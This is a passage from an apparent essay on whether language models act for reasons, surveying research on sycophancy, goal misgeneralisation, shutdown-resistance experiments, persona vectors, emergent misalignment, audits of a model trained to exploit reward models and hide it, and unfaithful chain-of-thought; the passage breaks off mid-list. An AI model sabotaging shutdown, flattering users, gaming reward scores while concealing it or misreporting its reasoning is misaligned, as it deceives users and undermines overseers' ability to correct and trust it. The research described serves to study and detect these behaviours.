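In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, although it needed only half. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake rather than as a means to open chests. Similarly, a model might learn to praise because praise pleased its raters, and then keep doing so even when nobody likes it.

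Even these tests do not rule out the minimiser. An agent that valued staying on the left and always did the opposite of what it valued would also have run through the wall. We can reject that explanation only by assuming that the agent is roughly rational.

### What if the outcome were already certain?

Another kind of test is to make an outcome certain and check whether the agent still acts as before. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on this idea. Under that definition, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been certain to bring about the outcome.

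In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would do so.

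More formally, suppose an agent follows policy π and could have followed another policy, π′. It intends a set of outcomes *Y* if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with *Y* fixed as it would be under π

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. Utility is a number for how good a result is for the agent. The full definition also leaves out circumstances in which the outcome would have happened whatever the agent did.

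Suppose that pleasing the user is worth 3 to the model, giving an honest opinion is worth 1, and nothing else matters to it. Praising the flawed essay is then worth 3 and honestly criticising it is worth 1, so the model praises it. If the user were certain to be pleased either way, criticism would be worth 3 + 1 = 4 and praise would still be worth 3, so the model would criticise the essay instead. The model therefore praised the essay with the intention of pleasing the user. If the user were certain to keep writing either way, the values would not change and the model would still praise the essay, so it did not intend to encourage her to keep writing.

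Looking for the smallest set also handles actions done for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. Giving also signs her up for a newsletter. The smallest set that satisfies the definition contains the three benefits but not the newsletter. The definition also works for the person who vacuums early for two reasons, each enough by itself, because it fixes both outcomes at once.

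Nobody can look up what an outcome is worth to a language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, in which they fix the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. By this test, the agent trained with coins in varied places intended to get the coin, but the first CoinRun agent did not, because it kept running to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it.

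The two versions of the test agree if the agent chooses the best available policy after every such change and switches between equally good policies in a particular way. This is an assumption about the planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting this assumption for the test to be useful, but they say it is unclear how far language models meet it.

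In one trial, a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that its first answer was meant to get him medical help.

Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it. The test would imply that GPT-4 had originally intended to teach him, but the added sentence also drew attention to what the instructions were for. GPT-4 may not have recognised this the first time, or the sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. When researchers fix an outcome by describing it in words, they may also change what the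 system notices or how it weighs its reasons.

### Testing the four explanations of the praise

The same risk arises with the flawed essay. To ensure that any reply would please the user, researchers might have her say that she enjoys criticism as much as praise. But even a model that doesn't act to please her might treat this as a request for criticism. It would be better to tell the model that someone else will read the reply and that the user will receive a warm letter whatever the reply says. Researchers could combine this test with others.

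| Change | The model takes the essay to be good | It aims to please | It aims to encourage | Essays trigger praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point out the contradiction in the figures | less praise | little change | little change | no change |
| Make it certain that the user will be pleased | no change | praise may fall | little change | no change |
| Make it certain that the user will keep writing | no change | little change | praise may fall | no change |
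| Replace the essay with a weak business plan | depends on how good it seems | praise continues | praise continues if it would encourage the user | praise stops |

In the second and third rows, praise may fall but need not. Once the user is certain to be pleased, a model that aims only to please has no reason to prefer praise or criticism, so it may keep praising. It will switch only if something else, such as honesty, favours criticism. A fall in praise is therefore good evidence that the model aimed to please, but steady praise is only weak evidence that it did not.

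A long enough list of triggers could match any pattern of results in the table. However, someone who proposes such a list has to add a new trigger after each surprising result, whereas the claim that the model aims to please predicts the results in advance. This gives us some reason to prefer the goal as an explanation, if we assume that an elaborate imitation of a goal is unlikely.

### Does a model that resists shutdown want to survive?

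In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind investigated a more worrying case, reported by Palisade Research, an AI research organisation, in which some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in a simulated environment. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine they were running on. One explanation was that the models wanted to survive. Another was that their instructions conflicted, since they could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown.

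The DeepMind team ran a similar environment 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so even looking around first counted as a failure. With no advance warning of a shutdown, it complied 7 per cent of the time. When the instructions warned that a shutdown might come and told the model to allow it, compliance rose to 84 per cent. Compliance reached 100 per cent when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and stayed there when the model was also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, made no attempt to avoid shutdown under the clearer instructions in 500 runs each.

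In a final version, the team went back to the original instructions but sent the shutdown message only after the model had finished the problems. All three models complied every time, which suggests that they had resisted earlier in order to finish the task. This version is close to Ward and colleagues' test because it guarantees one outcome, finishing the task.

This is strong evidence against a powerful drive to survive in this environment. The team accepts that the models could still have a weaker drive that clear instructions outweigh. Resistance can also be harmful without a drive to survive. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that resists being switched off because it intends to stay on as a means to fetching coffee. A model with almost any task has the same reason to avoid shutdown, and developers may not foresee every case in which they need to tell it not to resist.

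The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. In a third of the runs where Gemini received no warning and failed to comply, it raised the possibility in its written reasoning that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. After a warning, it failed to comply in fewer runs, but raised this possibility in 89 per cent of those failures.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, and how often they did so depended on how strongly and clearly they were instructed to allow it. Surprisingly, models obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which normally comes from the developer, than in the user's message.

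### Is there a stable tendency to explain?

If behaviour depends this much on wording, there may be no settled tendency for a reason to explain. Researchers have studied this most directly by asking models to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, and then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

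*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

No set of utilities would predict haphazard choices well, but the fit improved as models became larger. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* less than 1 per cent of the time. When they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States.

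In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested that last result by changing the answers the model could give. When GPT-4o had to favour one country or the other on a four-point scale, it again valued lives unequally. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. In a separate test of five models, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words often changed the results by more than people in different countries typically differ.

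These findings are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, spelling, phrasing and labels of their questions, and GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same, but they always required a choice. Khan and colleagues showed that the ranking of countries could disappear when the model did not have to choose. The studies don't establish whether GPT-4o had no real preference or training had taught it to give a neutral answer when asked about the value of human lives. A ranking that appears only when the model has to choose may just be a way of breaking ties. Someone who always takes the left-hand one of two identical cups has a stable disposition, but she need not think anything counts in favour of that cup.

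More recent work supports parts of both findings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) asked models to choose between real tasks instead of descriptions of outcomes, and again found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that circular preferences reflect several rankings within one model, and are not just errors. If so, a model may have stable tendencies in each kind of situation without one set of wants that explains them all.

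A stable ranking may still have no influence on anything else a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and used them to predict new choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, incident reports and summaries of grant proposals for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did every task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked highly and once for one it had ranked low. Other models judged the entries without being told which outcome each was for.

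The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because work written after a direct appeal for effort beat work written without one 76.8 per cent of the time. They also took account of what the sponsor would fund, since a plainly harmful cause made their work worse. They may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may try equally hard for any acceptable cause, as a conscientious translator might. But in this experiment the models' rankings, like the rat's avoidance of poisoned food, predicted one kind of response and did not affect their other behaviour.

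Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, address the problem of the unknown planner. They had models play three games in which a player's own gain can conflict with the good of the group or the environment. They estimated from the moves both what each model valued and how it fell short of pursuing it. For example, a model might look only one step ahead, repeat its last move or sometimes choose at random. These possibilities are still assumptions about planning, but they are explicit, and they keep the method from counting every habit or mistake as a preference.

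Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played. However, an account of a model's values and planning based on one game helped predict its moves in the others. This is better evidence of a stable tendency than consistent answers to one kind of question. Researchers could study praise in the same way. They could estimate from a model's replies to essays how much it values pleasing people, then predict which essay it would choose for a prize when the writers will never learn the result.

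## Do learned tendencies have internal causes that can be read as concepts?

Even if we could predict which essay a model would choose for a prize, we would not know what in the network produced the choice. Researchers have found directions in activation space that go with traits such as sycophancy, and they can make a model more or less sycophantic by pushing its activations along them. Such a direction may mark a trait of the model rather than a concept the model uses, as Chalmers points out about the sycophancy unit in Claude 3 Sonnet. He adds that other units might correspond to whole propositions, or to attitudes such as uncertainty, so we cannot tell what kind of state a unit is just by giving it a readable label.

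Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which a model seems to use a concept. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A unit for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this unit and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The model combined the Texas unit with the question about capitals to reach an answer, so the unit did more than make the model talk about Texas.

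In the flawed essay example, similar evidence would be a state that represents pleasing the user and combines with what the model knows about that user. If the user enjoys blunt criticism, strengthening this state should make the reply blunter. Strengthening a state that only marks a flattering manner would produce more praise for any user.

### Finding a persona vector

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a method for finding the direction that goes with a trait, which they called a persona vector. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used a version that works as follows:

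1. Describe a trait and write two opposed instructions, one that calls for the trait and one that calls for its opposite.
2. Ask the model the same questions under both instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, and an evil reply is to take the cash and return the wallet empty.
3. Have another model score each reply from 0 to 100 for how well it shows the intended trait and for whether it makes sense. Discard replies that fail on either count.
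4. Record the activations at one layer while the model writes each remaining reply, and average them for each group.
5. Subtract one average from the other:

*v* = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Their average activations are (3, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 2) for plain ones, and subtracting the second pair from the first gives the vector (2, −1). To measure how flattering a new reply is, researchers multiply its activations by the matching numbers in the vector and add the results. The average flattering reply gets 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, the average plain reply gets 0, and a reply with activations (2.5, 1) gets 4. Researchers can also take this reading before the model replies to predict how flattering the reply will be. They can use the vector to monitor whether fine-tuning is pushing a model towards a trait, and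 to filter out training data that would strengthen it.

They change the trait by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. For example, adding half the vector to the plain average gives (2, 1.5), which is halfway to the flattering average.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait steerable if the model normally scored below 70 out of 100 for it and steering at full strength raised the score by at least 10 points. They found 28 steerable traits in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Sycophancy was among the traits that increased most. Most of the other traits, such as empathy with patients, were already strong and changed little.

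The evil trait needed a different approach because gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil replies, leaving the researchers no examples from which to calculate a vector. They instead took a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model. This vector made the original model behave in evil ways too, although some refusals still appeared in its chain of thought. A model can therefore contain a direction for behaviour that it does not normally show.

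Persona vectors also appear very early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them at 17 points while OLMo-3-7B was learning to predict text. The first useful vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of this training, and they still steered the finished model. Later training with human preferences could therefore strengthen or weaken an existing direction for sycophancy rather than having to create one.

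However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of this first stage of training. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If such different vectors can strengthen the same trait, we shouldn't treat any one of them as the model's single concept of that trait.

### What steering shows about causes and reasons

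Steering is good evidence about causes because researchers change one thing inside the model and its replies become more sycophantic on many unrelated questions. This counts against the idea that the model has a separate habit of flattery for each subject. The result does not show that the same direction produced the praise for the flawed essay. To test that, researchers would have to subtract the vector while the model replies to that essay and see whether it praises the essay less.

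Even then, they would not have found the model's reason, because a state could make the model flatter more without the model taking anything as a reason to flatter.

Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about the method that translates activations into sentences and back. In one experiment, the method translated a model's activations into a description in which even numbers were rewarded. Researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" and adjusted the activations to match, as they had with the rabbit and the mouse, and the model's choices changed. The method's developers took this as evidence about what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might be a belief, a representation of the task's instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and that all of these would respond to the change in the same way.

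This problem is worse for persona vectors because their examples come from a model told to flatter. The vector may partly represent having received that instruction. Testing it on a user who enjoys criticism would help distinguish a flattering manner from an aim to please, since pleasing that user would require criticism.

### From insecure code to robbing a bank

A side effect of fine-tuning provides better evidence that one internal state can produce many different acts. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and argued for enslaving humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

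Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

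The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where a model receives a score for each answer but no examples to copy. Because a score carries so little information, the researchers suggest that the training drew on something the model had already learned.

To find it, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units on GPT-4o's activations. They compared how active each unit was before and after the harmful fine-tuning, on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned replies. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 units whose activity had risen most, and picked the ten that made it most misaligned while keeping at least 90 per cent of its replies coherent.

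The most powerful unit responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in web text, so the researchers named it the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model reply like a comically evil character, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity alone separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

The unit can also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Clear misalignment appeared when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code.

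Wang and colleagues propose a plausible explanation. While learning to predict text, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens whatever makes such code more likely, including the tendency to imitate villains. Villains also do many other bad things, so those become more likely too.

### Does one concept explain all these acts?

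Gareth Evans thought that several abilities probably depend on a single underlying state if people who lose one tend to lose the others. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this kind when they took a model that the insecure code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its malicious replies to general questions almost disappeared. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of replies misaligned. Training on one subject had therefore weakened bad behaviour in others.

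But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. So part of the tendency to write insecure code seems separate from the general tendency to be malicious.

The malicious behaviour also has more than one cause. Strengthening the toxic persona led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while a unit for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice, and had a more active unit for sarcasm in fiction. Wang and colleagues found that the kinds of misbehaviour each fine-tuned model showed did not match those produced by any single unit, so a single label such as "toxic persona" describes only part of what happened.

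Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar mixture in four smaller open-weight models. About a fifth of the 126 units they selected could produce misalignment. In one model, strengthening a single unit made 62 per cent of replies misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Units chosen at random had almost no effect, so the misalignment was not simply a result of disturbing the network. In another model, the three strongest units produced different kinds of reply to the same prompt. One reply said that everyone should worship the speaker, another laid down moral rules for men and women, and the third called for mass mobilisation.

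Stopping a behaviour by changing an internal state does not show that the state caused the behaviour. The units that produced misalignment most strongly were often not the ones whose suppression removed it, and strengthening an apparently unrelated unit could also remove it. For example, strengthening a unit for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced one model's misaligned replies from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent, but a lack of polite uncertainty does not plausibly explain why the model had recommended crimes.

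Vetter and colleagues also looked at which web pages activate the harmful units, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make models misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material worked better, making up to 10.8 per cent of replies misaligned. One interpretation is that the model already has the persona, and fine-tuning connects that persona to the model's role as an assistant.

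If so, Chalmers's distinction may not divide units into two separate groups. The same villain unit may help a model represent a character when it reads a novel, much as a concept would, and give the model a villain's manner when it replies to a user. To say whether the unit is a concept or the sign of a trait, we would have to know how the model is using it.

Even if a single persona were behind all the bad behaviour, it might not be a reason. A man may shout because he is irritable, but his reason for shouting may be that someone took his parking space. We can still use a trait to predict which considerations are likely to move someone, since a greedy person is more easily moved by the prospect of profit. A toxic persona might work in this way if it made harming people count in favour of a reply, or it might only make the model write like a villain. Researchers could not tell which by counting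 malicious replies, but they could offer a steered model several plans and check whether it prefers the most harmful one, and whether it stops preferring that plan when the plan turns out to be harmless.

### Looking for an objective without knowing what it is

In these studies researchers already knew which trait they were looking for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic instead asked teams to investigate a model without telling them its hidden objective. The objective concerned reward models, which score a model's replies during training. The researchers had given the model 52 false beliefs about which replies reward models score highly (Kocher, West and colleagues, *Diff Mining*, 2026). For example, it believed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong, and to replies that put a chemical element's atomic number in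 brackets.

The researchers then trained the model to hide what it was doing. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which uses a public copy of the model, describes the copy as exploiting these invented preferences but never admitting it when asked directly. Because the preferences are invented, outsiders cannot recognise the cheating from the replies alone.

This makes the model a useful test case for the generality condition. Its seemingly unrelated habits of adding chocolate to recipes and atomic numbers to chemistry answers make sense together if it aims at a high score and believes that both will earn one. An auditor who notices the chocolate has found a disposition, and can find a candidate for the model's reason by working out the aim.

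Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026), but even tens of hours of work did not guarantee success. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents attempted the same task. They could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded only 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training data search were essential to success. In one run, an agent using the tools came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. These success rates may overstate their ability, because Anthropic had used the same task while developing the agents.

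Kocher and colleagues used a method that does not examine activations at all. They gave ordinary web text to a public copy of the model and to the version from before fine-tuning, and compared the scores that the two gave to each possible next word:

difference for a word = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning

They then counted which words most often had the largest increases. "AI" came top, and the list also included "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "chocolate". The words pointed to at least a third of the planted beliefs. But a list of words like this, or of active concepts, is not enough to tell what a model believes. Someone who saw "Kotlin" on the list, for example, could not tell that the belief was about reward models *penalising* a certain feature of Kotlin code.

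### Do readable states help auditors?

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this kind of test to 56 models, with 14 planted behaviours that include flattering users and agreeing with their mistakes. They trained each behaviour into models in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to teach the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

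Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the planted behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. It found flattery reliably because the model flattered people in its normal replies. The most successful additional tool used another model to write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue. This raised the success rate to 58 per cent without using any information from inside the network.

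Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained from documents with the weaker method of preventing confessions, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models trained with the stronger method.

They were very useful in particular cases. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI. An agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only converse with the model, and in 8 of 16 when a sparse autoencoder also showed it active units for regulation and criticism of government. In another case, the planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The tool showed units for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents did not connect these units to the cheating.

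Readable behaviour can mislead an auditor too. One model had a planted tendency to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Agents read accurate summaries of this behaviour but mistook it for sycophancy. The same mistake is possible with the flawed essay, since praise that seems meant to please might come from general cheerfulness.

Auditors may also report objectives that nobody planted. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on models without hidden behaviours, including an ordinary Llama model. In one test, the Llama model was told not to deny having a goal, and the auditor read 50 of its answers to a direct question. The auditor correctly concluded that nothing was hidden only 8 per cent of the time. It usually reported a goal of keeping users engaged, which the model had made up. Under two other sets of instructions,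 the auditor was right about half the time. So if an audit finds that a model aims to please, we need to know how often the auditor would report that aim in a model without it.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a written description of an activation can contain enough information to reconstruct it while wrongly explaining what it does. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested such descriptions on auditing tasks, including detecting whether a hint had misled a model. Performance improved on every task early in training, but longer training made it worse on some. We would expect this if reconstructing an activation and explaining it require partly different things.

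### When a readable belief does not guide the action

Even if researchers could read a model's beliefs accurately, they would still have to show that the model acts on them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence against assuming that it does, in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. At each step the model saw the whole grid as text, wrote out some reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The study covers 200 attempts and 3,194 decisions.

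The researchers used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door. They estimated how much it valued each situation from the moves it made, assuming that it was more likely to make a move if it valued the resulting situation more. They could then calculate the regret of a move, which is how much value the model lost by not making the best one:

regret = value of the best move − value of the chosen move

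The probes give a probability for each possible situation, so the researchers averaged the regret over all of them. They split the result into two parts:

expected regret = belief-action gap + value of information

The belief-action gap is how much the model loses by not choosing the best move given its beliefs. The value of information is how much more the model could gain if it had exact information about its situation before it moved.

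Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to being in square A and 0.4 to square B. Moving left is worth 1 in A and nothing in B, moving right is worth 1 in B and nothing in A, and moving up is worth 0.2 in both. The model moves up.

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average value if it knew its square | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 | 1 |
| Best single move given its beliefs (left) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.6 |
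| Move it made (up) | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.6 − 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Value of information | 1 − 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Expected regret | 0.4 + 0.4 | 0.8 |

Knowing its position better would not have removed the first loss of 0.4, because moving left was already the better choice given what it believed.

Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with the moves it made when they forced it to choose immediately. After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, and the average belief-action gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. But the value of information rose from 0.214 to 0.314, because the probes gave a less definite picture of the model's position after it had reasoned. Total expected regret therefore fell only from 0.681 to 0.582.

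These figures depend on rough estimates. In situations that were not in their training data, the probes identified the exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. The estimated values predicted 29.2 per cent of moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. The researchers estimated the values separately for each stage, so some of the fall in the gap may come from a better estimate of what the model valued. Probe errors are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the gap fell from 0.514 to 0.288 even among decisions for which every probe was correct.

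Some individual mistakes are easier to interpret. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. The information was available to the model but did not prevent the move.

### Choices that settle before the model states them

For 1,276 decisions, the researchers also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. The model gave the move it would eventually make an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning and 0.92 by the last quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, after an average of six changes.

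For 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the model committed in writing to a move. In 99.87 per cent of these, its preference had settled before that point, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier.

The model changed its preferred move 682 times, but at least one of its six reports about the current situation changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of these cases. This gives little support to a simple picture in which the model discovers a fact and then changes its move because of it. The reports still had some connection to its choices, since they helped somewhat to predict when a good preference was about to become worse. A model might also change its mind because it has thought further about the same facts, as people do.

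Editing the written reasoning strongly affected the model's choice of move. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7. It still switched 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

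Editing activations was much less effective. The researchers pushed activations towards a particular move at a place where the activations predicted fairly well how decided the model was. This produced the move 3.6 per cent of the time, exactly as often as a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations at the last 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases at the most effective layer.

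In this test, the researchers could read how decided the model was, but they did not edit a belief about the key or a wall, which limits what the test shows about reading reasons. They do not conclude that the model ignores how decided it is, because another edit might work, or the model might use the information in a way that these edits did not reach. The grid is also much simpler than most settings where people use language models.

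Even so, the edits and the collisions with walls both count against treating a readable state as a reason without further tests, because the model may not act on that state. If a probe showed that the model had noticed the contradiction in the essay's figures, we would have grounds to doubt that it took the essay to be good. We would still not know whether it set the contradiction aside to please the user or whether the contradiction never influenced its reply.

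## Do a model's stated reasons match what produced its action?

One way to find out whether the contradiction influenced the reply is to ask the model. It might answer that it praised the essay because the examples were vivid and the structure was clear. That explanation could be sensible, and accurate about the essay, without reporting what led the model to praise it. Researchers can train models to report their tendencies, but most explanations of single actions come from models without such training.

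### A test of faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the action. Researchers can test it by changing factors that might have influenced the action. A faithful explanation should cite the factors whose change alters the action, and no others.

Imagine that researchers ask a model 100 times for its opinion of the flawed essay, and each time also ask for its reasons. They then change one thing at a time and ask again, with these results:

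| Change | Replies with praise | Fall in praise | Original explanations citing this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | – | – |
| Replace the vivid examples with dull ones | 88 | 2 | 80% |
| Put the paragraphs in a confusing order | 85 | 5 | 60% |
| Say that a stranger wrote the essay | 40 | 50 | 0% |

Most of the explanations cite the essay's examples, which made almost no difference, and none mentions who wrote the essay, although that had a large effect. Someone who relied on these explanations would wrongly expect the model to criticise an essay with dull examples.

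Applying the test takes some judgement. The model would not have praised a blank page, but pointing this out doesn't usefully answer someone who asks for its reasons. A correct explanation can also seem to fail the test if either the examples or the structure would have been enough for praise on its own, as with the person who vacuums early for two reasons.

An explanation can pass a faithfulness test without giving a motivating reason. A model might explain that essays simply trigger praise in it, and this could be faithful. The test bears on the counterfactual condition, but it does not show whether a factor counted in favour of the praise.

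### People misreport their reasons too

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people's stated reasons often don't match what produced their actions. In one experiment, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None of them mentioned position when giving reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing what did.

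The shoppers may still have had reasons. A shopper might have looked at the pairs from left to right, thought the last was better knitted, and chosen it for that reason. Its position would explain why she thought so, but her motivating reason would be the quality of the knitting as she saw it. Her explanation would report that reason correctly, though it would leave out the effect of position.

Learning that the user wrote the essay might likewise lead the model to overrate it, and the model might then praise the essay because it judges it to be good. Researchers could distinguish this from an aim to please the user by asking the model for a grade that the user will never see.

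### How a model adds 36 and 59

Sometimes an explanation cites the right inputs but describes the wrong process. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the Anthropic study with the Dallas and Austin experiment, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

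The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method of adding during training. The method it described and the method it used give the same answers whenever they work, so the researchers had to look inside the network to expose the false explanation, which changing the numbers would not have done.

The model misreported its procedure, but it did not obviously misreport its reason. Whichever method it used, its reason for answering "95" could be that 36 and 59 make 95. The model also gave its account after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to reach the answer.

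### Hints that change the answer

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested explanations that models write before they answer. In one experiment, the models saw sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. They then tended to choose A for a new question as well, and they argued for A in their chains of thought without mentioning the pattern.

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. The paper suggests that training with fixed rules for scoring answers may encourage this.

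The rates still vary widely, as Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found by testing 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, chosen at random.
3. If the model switches to that answer, count the hint as having influenced it.
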